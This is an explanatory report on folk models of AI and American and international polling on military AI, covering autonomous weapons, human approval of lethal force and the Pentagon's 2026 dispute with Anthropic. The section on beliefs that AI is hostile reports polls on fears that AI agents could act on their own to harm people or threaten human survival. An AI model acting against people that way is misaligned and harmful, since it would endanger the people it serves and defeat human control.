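# Public beliefs about AI and public demand for military AI policy

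## Folk models, military AI and how opinion on them is measured

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. It includes software that analyzes satellite images, plans evacuation routes, jams enemy communications or suggests targets for air strikes, and weapons that find and attack targets on their own. Several armies already use some of these systems in war, and diplomats at the United Nations are negotiating over which weapons to restrict. Researchers have asked people in many countries which uses they would allow.

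Most survey respondents know military AI only second-hand, as Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *Beyond Killer Robots*, so they rely on beliefs that come easily to mind. Some of these beliefs are about war or morality. Others are ideas of AI as a tool, a mind, a calculator that never makes mistakes, or an enemy. The central question is whether these ideas of AI explain what people want governments to allow, limit or ban in military AI, or whether other factors explain it better.

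### What a folk model is

A folk model is an everyday, often unspoken understanding of how something works, which people use to explain and predict what it does. People share these models and pick them up from daily life and conversation, not from textbooks. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), Kempton interviewed Michigan residents about their thermostats and found two folk models. Some people thought a thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off. Others thought it works like a valve, with a higher setting giving a stronger flow of heat. One man compared it to a car's gas pedal and said that when he was cold he might turn it up high to get the heat out fast. Engineers reject the valve model, but Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held it, and he thought it might serve them quite well from day to day.

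Folk models also affect which expert advice people follow. Wash (2010), in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, identified eight folk models of viruses and hackers that home computer users relied on to choose security software and to justify ignoring professional advice. Researchers and policymakers also hold folk theories of AI alongside their technical knowledge. Lin (2026) writes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the education of the person who gives it.

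A folk model of AI has three parts, and they can come apart.

- **What AI can do.** Someone may believe that software recognises a tank better than a soldier does, or that it cannot tell a tank from a bus.
- **How it fails.** Some people assume that a machine's output is objective and free of error, an assumption known as belief in infallibility. Others expect sudden, senseless mistakes.
- **Whether it has aims.** Some people think that AI wants nothing. Others credit it with intentions, which is a form of anthropomorphism, the attributing of human qualities to something that is not human.

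Psychologists study beliefs about aims as part of mind perception, which is how far people credit something with the capacity to think and plan, and the capacity to feel. People can attribute either capacity without the other, so *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) treats beliefs about AI's autonomy separately from beliefs about its sentience. Lin similarly distinguishes competence at a task from agency. A person can think an AI system is extremely capable and still think it has no agency. Folk theories can also extend to the motives of a system's builders, as *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) notes. This matters for weapons because a person who sees no aims in the machine may see many in the company or defence ministry behind it.

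Suppose an army's software scans drone video and marks a truck in a village as a rocket launcher. One citizen thinks of the software as a calculator. She believes it has no stake in the answer and is right unless somebody entered bad data, so she wants to know whether the video was clear. Her neighbour thinks of the same software as a mind. He believes it has formed a judgment, which may be hasty or prejudiced, and he wonders what it is trying to achieve and who could overrule it.

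The same range of ideas about AI exists within the industry. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of news articles and social media posts. They found views of AI ranging from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind".

Neither picture of AI is enough to predict which policy a person will support. Someone who sees military AI as a calculator may welcome it because it does not panic, or reject it because a calculator cannot recognise a family sheltering under a truck. Someone who sees it as a mind may fear that they cannot control it, or may prefer it to an unguided bomb.

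### Too little trust and too much

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of human judgment even when the machine is at least as good. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, either by acting on a wrong recommendation or by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, describe a deadly case of people rejecting a machine's advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgment.

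The public can make both errors, accepting an algorithm's bad advice and rejecting its good advice. Some people are more prone to one error and some to the other, and the same person may make both at different times. When Kahn and colleagues had members of the public identify aircraft with an algorithm's help, people switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 9.0% of the trials analysed and rejected correct advice in 45.1%.

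Both terms describe how people respond to a recommendation, not their opinions on policy. Someone who ignores a route-planning app, or who follows it when its directions are wrong, may be for or against a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

### Two questions that sort military AI

Public debate tends to treat military AI as one thing, usually a killer robot. Jungherr and colleagues instead classify its uses by whether lethal force is involved and how much of the decision is left to the machine. They wrote one item for each of the six combinations for a survey in nine countries. The table lists paraphrases of those items.

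| How much is left to the machine | No lethal force | Lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| It informs, and people decide | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| It proposes an action, and a person approves | Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | Suggests attack options during combat |
| It acts alone | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

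The top row covers decision-support systems, software that analyses information and recommends options while a human decides. One example is the US Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that one American corps, with twenty people using Maven, performed comparably to an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand. They also cite press reports that, in the 2026 war against Iran, Maven brought commanders information in minutes rather than the hours or days it had once taken.

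An example of human approval of each strike is a drone that picks out a vehicle, shows it to an operator and fires only if the operator agrees. The bottom-right cell, full autonomy with lethal force, describes a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human approval.

The distinctions between the rows are less clear in practice. An operator who has ten seconds to judge a blurred image and habitually agrees with the system is formally in the loop but contributes little. For this reason, lawyers and ethicists speak of meaningful human control, which, according to Jungherr and colleagues, requires a person who can understand what the system is doing, watch it in real time, intervene, and answer for the result. Automation bias weakens this control, so a citizen who is comfortable with "a human approves" may be assuming more checking than takes place.

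An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. International forums have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, but the group accepted that wording only provisionally. The Congressional Research Service refers readers to the definition in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons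 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems.

If specialists conflate them, people answering a questionnaire will too. When a pollster asks about "autonomous weapons" without defining the term, each respondent defines it from a folk model, and two people who give the same answer may have different weapons in mind.

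### Three kinds of evidence

An opinion poll with a good sample can estimate the share of a country's people who oppose autonomous weapons to within a few percentage points. It doesn't show why they oppose them, and a differently worded question could give a different result.

In **correlational surveys**, researchers ask the same people about several things and measure which answers go together. If a survey finds that people who see AI as a mind are less willing to accept autonomous weapons, there are several possible explanations. Seeing AI as a mind may cause the reluctance, people who already dislike such weapons may come to describe them as scheming, or a third factor, such as a taste for certain films, may produce both. Researchers narrow the possibilities with regression, a statistical method that compares people who are alike in age, education and whatever else the survey measured.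 Regression cannot adjust for factors the survey did not measure, and it rarely settles which of two beliefs came first.

**Survey experiments** deal with this problem by randomly giving respondents different information or wording. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce comes from the text or video.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) divided 470 American adults without a background in computing into four groups. Three groups watched a short video that presented large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as machines, tools or companions. The fourth watched no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and ending. Everyone then rated how far such models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions and feeling tired. The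 group that saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the others, and a second study of 604 people nine months later found the same result. The machine and tool videos did not shift the ratings. A message of under five minutes can therefore lead people to attribute more mental capacities to AI, which a survey of existing beliefs could not have shown.

Experiments also have weaknesses. Researchers assign a message rather than a belief, and a message can change several beliefs at once. If a companion video made people both feel warmer towards AI and see more mind in it, either change could explain a rise in their support for military AI. An effect measured a minute after a video may fade within a week. Participants are often volunteers from an online panel, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the national population.

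Most evidence on public attitudes to AI comes from the weaker study designs. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments. They also warn that researchers use "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. Trusting a system's accuracy, being willing to use it and wanting the state to permit it are different things. Public demand here refers to the last of these, meaning stated support for using or developing military AI, or for limits, treaties and bans.

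Many of these studies report their results as odds ratios. In an invented experiment with 200 people, half read that an autonomous weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers, and 60 of these 100 support it. The other half read nothing, and 40 of 100 support it. Odds are the number who say yes divided by the number who say no, so the odds are 60/40 = 1.5 in the first group and 40/60 ≈ 0.67 in the second. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, which is 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the text lowered support.

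When support for the weapon rises from 40% to 60%, one and a half times as many people support it, but the odds ratio is 2.25. This is commonly misread as 2.25 times as many supporters. An odds ratio is also hard to interpret without the starting level. The same 2.25 would raise support from 90% to only about 95%.

### Four explanations

Four explanations compete to account for public support and opposition.

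1. **Expected errors.** People oppose autonomous weapons because they expect worse results, such as more dead civilians, which makes theirs an outcome-based opposition that could change if the results did.
2. **Moral conviction.** People hold that machines should not decide who dies, however well the machines perform, a position known as principled opposition.
3. **Threat and military power.** People judge military AI as they judge any other military strength, so support rises with fear of an enemy and with hawkishness, a general readiness to see military force as legitimate and necessary.
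4. **Attitudes carried over from everyday AI.** People who think that AI does good in ordinary life extend the same goodwill to its military uses.

All four explanations can apply to the same person, so the dispute is over how much each one matters. They differ in how much they depend on folk models. Expected errors depend directly on beliefs about how AI fails, and the carry-over from everyday life depends on general beliefs about what AI is good for. Moral conviction may need only the belief that a machine is not a person, and hawkish views need hardly any beliefs about AI. The explanations also lead to different predictions. If people learn that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, opposition based on expected errors should shrink, while opposition based on moral conviction should not change.

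## What the public asks for in polls, and whether governments listen

In a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center, about eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for their government. The Associated Press runs the center with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Democrats and Republicans gave human control similar weight (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Slightly under half of adults rated competition with China as highly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

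Support for rules on AI companies is just as broad. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 86% of adults backed independent safety standards for AI developers even if these slowed development. But neither pollster mentioned weapons in these questions. Someone who wants AI under human control may be thinking of chatbots or the power grid, so these majorities do not show support for any particular weapons policy.

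Opinion on military uses is more divided. An earlier Quinnipiac University poll, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone on 19–23 March 2026. It found 51% against the military using AI to select targets and 36% in favour. The public split 45% to 44% on military use of AI in surveillance for security purposes. Adults born from 1997 onwards opposed AI target selection by 69% to 24%, while those born between 1928 and 1945 supported it by 47% to 32%.

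The United States was then at war with Iran, and its commanders were using the Maven targeting system there. In early March, Michigan Public (2026) reported a poll in which 56% of Americans opposed the military action and 44% supported it. The war's unpopularity may have raised opposition to AI targeting, but Quinnipiac's published results do not mention Iran, so it is unclear how many respondents had the war in mind. It is also unclear whether respondents took "select" to mean suggesting targets to an officer or attacking them without an officer's involvement.

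### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute had brought these questions into the news a few weeks earlier. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract, on the condition that the military not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to allow broader access or lose the contract, and Anthropic refused. By early March, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), the Pentagon had formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers the government considers a security danger, and Anthropic had challenged the designation in federal court.

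The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* defends that position, arguing that a company's terms of service should not override the military's lawful missions. It adds that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, so Anthropic had the protection it was asking for. This argument is weaker for autonomous weapons, because American policy does not prohibit them.

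The Pentagon also said that it had no intention of taking humans out of targeting decisions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) noted that its disagreement with Anthropic could depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". If both sides say they want humans to make targeting decisions, a poll showing a large majority for this does not favour either of them.

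On 25 February, before the designation, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank on technology policy. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% said a human should always make the final decision on lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. Three-quarters said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

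Democrats and Republicans disagreed much more about the dispute itself. Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters on 8–12 March, described both positions and asked which they sided with. Overall, 47% chose Anthropic and 31% chose Hegseth. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Two weeks earlier, ITIF's poll had found Republicans who knew of the dispute much more evenly split, with 44% calling the penalties on Anthropic necessary for national security and 39% calling them government overreach. Opinion may have become more partisan in between. Naming Hegseth in the Change Research question may also have prompted Republicans to answer out of party loyalty.

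Support for limits set by companies depended on the other answers offered. In ITIF's poll, 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even against the government's wishes. When the alternative was full military access, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons, and 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. Change Research included a compromise as a third answer, which 23% chose, while 42% chose the company's right to decide and 17% chose the military's right to use any important American technology.

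These majorities probably reflect support for the limits more than trust in the companies. When ITIF's pollsters asked adults whom they trusted most on AI decisions, only 14% chose AI companies, the same share as chose the military. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22%, and a quarter were not sure.

### How the wording changes the answers

Morning Consult ran another poll of 2,200 adults on 6–8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that advocates on AI policy. The group had an interest in the result. Its president, Brad Carson, and its vice president of policy had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation of Anthropic, according to *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026).

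That headline overstates the results on surveillance. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which gives the full wording of all ten questions, 76% were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance, but only 57% supported limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools, and 26% opposed them. The claim about weapons is better supported, as 72% favoured "requiring that a human operator must approve the use of lethal force".

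Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology, conducted the other major survey on the subject, questioning 3,128 adults from 25 April to 5 May 2025. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports two results on autonomous weapons, one from a question that doesn't mention rivals and one from a question in which other nations develop the weapons first. The table shows them beside the 2026 figures.

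| Subject of the question | Source | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | Vigers and Lall | 39% | 48% |
| The same, if other nations develop them first | Vigers and Lall | 53% | 32% |
| The military using AI to select targets | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 36% | 51% |
| AI weapons deciding on their own when to kill | Americans for Responsible Innovation | 29% | 57% |
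| A rule that a human operator must approve lethal force | Americans for Responsible Innovation | 72% | 13% |

The last two rows come from the same people on the same days, but the answers are inconsistent. Although 29% believed that AI weapons should be allowed to kill on their own, only 13% opposed a rule requiring human approval. At least 16% of the sample therefore accepted unsupervised killing in one answer but supported the rule or were unsure about it in the other.

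A flaw in the questionnaire probably explains part of the gap. Morning Consult asked a yes-or-no question about whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own", but the answer choices ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The question ended with "without a human making the final decision", so a hurried respondent could have ticked "agree" to mean that a human should make the final decision. The 29% may therefore overstate support for weapons that kill without human approval.

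Another of the group's questions had the opposite weakness. Three-quarters of adults agreed that decisions on lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment" rather than being "left entirely" to AI systems. People tend to agree with survey statements, and this one is especially easy to accept. Respondents could not say whether an officer's hurried approval would be enough.

ITIF's pollsters distinguished between researching AI-controlled weapons and deploying them. Only 21% of respondents wanted the United States to develop and deploy such weapons, while 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them and 13% opposed any research. Yet 71% agreed with a longer statement that the country should research and develop these weapons to understand them and defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them. A politician could therefore use the same poll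 to claim that the public rejects autonomous weapons, citing the 21%, or that it supports building them, citing the 71%.

Only the longer statement mentions enemies, and they matter in Gallup's results too. When the question supposes that other nations have the weapons first, support rises by 14 percentage points and opposition falls by 16. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that strong support more than doubles, to 25%. The headline names China, but Vigers and Lall refer only to "other nations", so it is unclear from the survey whether naming China would have shifted opinion more than naming, say, France. Vigers and Lall also do not describe any random assignment, and people who answer two versions of a question in a row may change their answer partly because they sense that a change is expected. Even so, a shift this large is hard to attribute to question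 order alone. A later section discusses why a rival's weapons should raise support.

Question wording also makes it hard to tell whether opposition has fallen over the years. The best-known international poll is from Ipsos, which surveyed adults in 26 countries in December 2018 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons. About 61% opposed the use of such weapons in war. A repeat poll in 28 countries two years later found almost the same result. In several of the poorer countries, the online panels were more urban and better educated than the population, so the average represents people who are online there better than the population as a whole.

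The drop from 61% in the Ipsos poll to 48% in Gallup's doesn't show that opinion changed, because the polls asked different people different questions. Ipsos asked people in many countries about use in war, after explaining that the weapons choose and attack targets without human intervention, while Gallup asked Americans about development. A person can oppose using a weapon and still want their country to know how to build one, as half of ITIF's respondents did. Jungherr and colleagues' nine-country survey is the recent survey closest in scope to the Ipsos poll, but it asks about six particular uses of military AI, so its results can't be compared directly with the Ipsos figure.

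None of the questions above is about an international treaty, although Ipsos worked for a coalition campaigning for one. People who oppose a weapon may not support a treaty against it, because they may doubt that rivals would comply. The change in Gallup's figures when other nations move first suggests that many Americans who oppose autonomous weapons would stop opposing them if they thought the other side was cheating. To measure demand for a treaty, pollsters would have to ask about one, and ideally vary whether the respondent's country, its allies and its rivals had signed it.

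### Whether opinion reaches officials

Public opinion can affect policy only if policymakers notice it and respond, and there is some experimental evidence that they do. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) summarises three such studies. Chu and Recchia found in 2022 that showing British members of Parliament data on public opinion changed their views on international issues. Lin-Greenberg found in 2021 that public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. Smetana and colleagues found in 2025 that public preferences can affect policymakers' willingness to support the use of nuclear weapons.

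As Allison and colleagues describe them, none of the three studies concerned AI. They also measured what officials told researchers, which can differ from what officials sign. A politician who moves towards the public's view in a confidential survey, where doing so has no consequences, may not do so when a defence ministry, a manufacturer and an ally all oppose the change. The studies do make it implausible that officials are indifferent to public opinion on the use of force, and the nuclear result suggests that opinion also matters to them when they choose between weapons.

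In the experiments, officials also received a clear message about what the public wanted, whereas real polls on military AI contradict one another, as the two ITIF figures on weapons research do. A defence minister who wants autonomous weapons can cite Gallup's 53%, and an opponent can cite the 79% in ITIF's poll who want a human to make the final decision.

There is little sign that polls changed anything in 2026. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after ITIF had published its finding that most adults would let AI companies restrict military uses. Polls released after the designation had similar results. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), from Demand Progress, an advocacy group opposed to the administration's plans, reported on 11 March that 53% of voters thought the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access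 to AI for military operations. Officials had little reason to fear voters on this issue, because the majorities were just over half and most people had barely followed the dispute. In ITIF's poll, 12% had heard a lot about it and 56% had heard not much or nothing at all.

The June memorandum on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive came after the polls, but nobody has shown that the polls influenced it, and the update it ordered could either loosen or tighten the rules. On AI in general, the president's stated priorities differ from the public's. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development for fear that China would gain an advantage, while 64% of adults in the same poll said AI was developing too fast.

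Elections are a weak remedy when a government ignores majority opinion on military AI. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. A voter who wants humans to approve every strike has no obvious party to vote for on that issue, particularly since supporters of both parties hold that view and the Pentagon says it does too.

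Leaders can also shape public opinion. Allison and colleagues mention the Biden administration's decision to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, which a plurality of Democrats eventually backed and a majority of Republicans opposed. Party loyalty probably explains that split better than settled views on the weapons do, and the split over Anthropic looks similar. When people take their position from a politician they support, their poll answers cannot put independent pressure on that politician. The demand that humans make decisions on lethal force is harder to explain this way, because Democrats and Republicans expressed it equally often while their leaders were in open conflict over Anthropic, which had tried to insist on it.

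## What people believe AI is, and where the beliefs come from

Americans of both parties want people to make decisions on lethal force, so party loyalty does not explain the preference. Their beliefs about AI might, but those beliefs are hard to measure. Most people have never put them into words, and a pollster who asks whether AI is a tool or a mind suggests two answers the respondent may not have thought of.

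### Twenty metaphors for AI

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, avoided this problem by asking Americans for metaphors. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited 12,933 people through the online recruitment platform Prolific, with about a thousand in each of twelve months. The samples closely matched the national population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. Participants finished the sentence "AI is like … because …" in their own words and were told there were no wrong answers. They then reported how often they used AI tools, how much they trusted AI and whether they meant to use it in future.

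The researchers kept 11,790 metaphors after discarding 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's. A language model turned each metaphor into 768 numbers representing its meaning, so that similar ideas had similar numbers, and clustering software sorted most of the metaphors into 50 groups. The researchers then merged related groups by hand. For example, they combined a group about stringing ideas together with one about a chef mixing ingredients and called the result "synthesizer". The final 20 metaphors covered about 90% of the answers. The table shows the six most common and several rarer ones.

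| Metaphor | Share of answers | Trend over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Falling |
| Assistant | 8% | Rising |
| Robot | 8% | Rising |
| Computer | 7% | Falling |
| Child | 4% | Rising |
| Genie | 4% | No clear change |
| Teacher | 3% | Rising |
| Friend | 2% | Rising |
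| God | 1% | Rising |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

Even the most common metaphor for AI accounts for only a tenth of the answers. None of the twenty metaphors is an enemy or a weapon, although some people who chose the robot mentioned the Terminator. The closest to an enemy is the thief, which 57 people chose, mostly because they thought AI steals creative work or jobs. The lack of enemies and weapons doesn't show that Americans were unafraid, because the researchers asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, which invites people to describe a mechanism rather than a danger.

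Cheng and colleagues then scored each metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, a language model estimated whether "he" or "she" would be more probable than "it" in place of "AI". The score is

log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ],

and a metaphor counts as human-like if the score is above zero. "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor is human-like. For warmth and competence, the researchers measured how close each metaphor was in meaning to words that people associate with being warm or cold, competent or incompetent. These scores run from −1 to 1.

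Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%, all in relative terms. The monthly share of human-like metaphors was about 20% to 30%, so most people were still comparing AI to things rather than persons when the study ended. The pronoun test also measures language more directly than belief, since someone who calls AI a teacher because it has all the answers may only mean that it is a good source of information.

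People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI. People who compared it to a thief trusted it less. But the metaphors explained only a small part of the variation in trust. Demographics and AI use accounted for 12% of it, adding the twenty metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. The direction of the effect is also unclear, because people who already distrust AI may compare it to a thief for that reason.

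Other experiments suggest that metaphors can affect policy preferences. In research on crime that Cheng and colleagues cite, describing crime as a virus infecting a city, rather than a beast preying on it, made people more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment. Cheng and colleagues didn't ask their own survey respondents about weapons or any other policy, so their results can't show whether people who think of AI as a brain and people who think of it as a thief want different rules for armies.

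The data end in August 2024, and the trend towards warmer views may not have lasted. Gallup's survey with Bentley University (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of people angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, and 48% of daily users were worried about it. These surveys measure feelings about AI and its effects, so they can't be compared directly with the metaphors. Someone may think of AI as a helpful assistant and still be angry about what employers do with it.

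### The belief that AI has a mind

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports three nationally representative surveys of American adults, one in 2021 and two in 2023, each with between 1,099 and 1,232 respondents. The surveys defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences. In each survey, about a fifth of respondents said that some existing robot or AI was sentient. In 2023, only 10% said this of ChatGPT. Some respondents may have assumed that a laboratory had a more advanced system than ChatGPT.

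More people saw minds in AI than the researchers had predicted before the first survey. The belief that today's AI can feel is a minority view, but the median respondent expected sentient AI to arrive within five years.

These figures are three years old and measure only the belief that AI can feel, which matters less for weapons than the belief that it can plan. The closest recent measure of belief that AI can think and act for itself comes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026) found that fewer than 30% of Americans thought generative AI could operate in the public's best interest or make the right decisions without human supervision.

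The university's researchers interpret this as a perception that AI has limited agency. The questions seem to measure confidence in AI's conduct at least as much as perceived agency. Someone who thinks AI is scheming would deny that it acts in the public interest, and so would someone who thinks it is just a faulty tool. A later section covers whether seeing a mind in AI changes what people want from governments.

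### The belief that AI is objective or free of error

Some of the metaphors imply that AI doesn't make mistakes. One participant compared it to a professor "because it always has the answer", and another to a brain that works without emotions. Others were less impressed, including one who compared it to an uncle who is right half the time.

Few people hold the general view that AI is infallible. The Wisconsin survey shows that most Americans do not expect AI to make correct decisions unsupervised, and ITIF's poll found the same doubt about military decisions. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* reports that people were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, handling their money or driving their taxis.

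Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll asked people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on AI alone, while 81% wanted both AI and a person. Doubts about accuracy can't fully explain this answer. Many respondents may have thought that a doctor and a machine would catch different mistakes, or they may have wanted somebody who could be held responsible. The same motives could explain the demand that a person approve every air strike, and proof that the machine was better at identifying targets would not remove them.

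People may still believe, without noticing, that AI is infallible at some tasks. Someone who would never let AI diagnose an illness might assume that software marking a tank in a photograph simply records what is there, as a thermometer records a temperature. None of these polls asked about such narrow tasks. They also measure what people say about AI in general, and someone who calls AI unreliable in a survey may still defer to its recommendation on a screen. A later section examines this.

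### The belief that AI is hostile

In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. These results suggest that most Americans now think of AI as a machine that could turn against humans.

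But Quinnipiac University also asked people which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The two polls are compatible, because a person can fear both dangers and still fear the people more. The choice shows that many of those who see AI as a threat to survival are thinking of a dictator, a terrorist or a company as much as a machine acting on its own.

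Other polls show that Americans have little trust in the people behind AI. In Quinnipiac University's survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange, 2026). A May poll by CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought AI companies and developers were trying to give themselves more power, but 71% also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

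Fear of a machine that attacks on its own and fear of the people who use it call for different military policies. A rule that a person must approve every strike protects against the machine acting alone, but not against a government that wants to use it to massacre people. Someone who mainly fears the users might want a treaty, controls on who can buy the weapons, or courts that can punish those who misuse them. When a poll asks only whether a human should approve the use of force, researchers can't tell which fear led someone to say yes.

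The phrase "act on their own to harm people" covers several beliefs. Respondents may be imagining a machine that mistakes a bus for a tank, one that carries out an instruction in a way nobody intended, or a hostile one that wants people to die. People with any of these fears could answer "worried," so the results don't show which one they had in mind.

The distinction between trusting AI and trusting the organisation that uses it also came up in Britain. *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports on four focus groups with 20 members of the public, aged 18 to 70, who discussed AI in general and then its uses in defence, from autonomous drones to logistics. The researchers identified this distinction as one of four themes, along with the role of humans, the ethics of using AI in defence, and where people get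 their information.

Many participants assumed that the armed forces were already using a variety of AI technologies. The researchers considered such assumptions misconceptions and traced them to a mixture of reputable sources, mass media stories and conspiracy theories. Twenty participants are too few to estimate how common these ideas are in Britain, but the discussions suggest that people combine news, rumour and fiction without keeping track of what came from where.

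### When a belief counts as a mistake

The British participants' assumption that commanders routinely use AI to find targets shows why it is risky to label beliefs as misconceptions. A belief about what armies use can become true or false as military practice changes. This one was probably mistaken in 2015, but it is right in 2026, with American commanders using Maven in Iran.

Beliefs about what AI is are harder to judge, because folk models are simplifications, as are all useful models. The thermostat owners Kempton studied misunderstood the mechanism, but many of their predictions about their homes were good enough. Lin offers a workable test for language models, under which a claim is a misconception when it blurs a distinction that matters and so leads people to a wrong conclusion about the system. By this test, comparing AI to a calculator is harmless unless someone concludes that correct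 input guarantees correct output.

Lin applies the test to six common beliefs about language models. Each is partly true.

| Belief | What is true in it | The wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| They are just autocomplete | Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text | Products built on them can do nothing impressive |
| They are the average of the internet | They learn patterns from a huge body of text | Their output must always be bland |
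| They only copy their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Everything they produce is copied |
| They remember everything about users, or nothing | Chatting does not change the model, but the product around it may store conversations | Every chat teaches the model, or no information is kept |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Companies do add separate filters | Removing the training would leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged |
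| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They perform many tasks without a human kind of mind | They have beliefs and rights, or their abilities are trivial |

Several of these errors make AI seem less capable than it is, whereas warnings about folk models of AI usually concern people who see too much of a mind in it. The belief that a language model is just autocomplete is mistaken because people use models as parts of larger systems. Lin gives the example of researchers who connected a language model to genetics databases. The combined system scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The underlying model still only predicted text, but it could now look things up.

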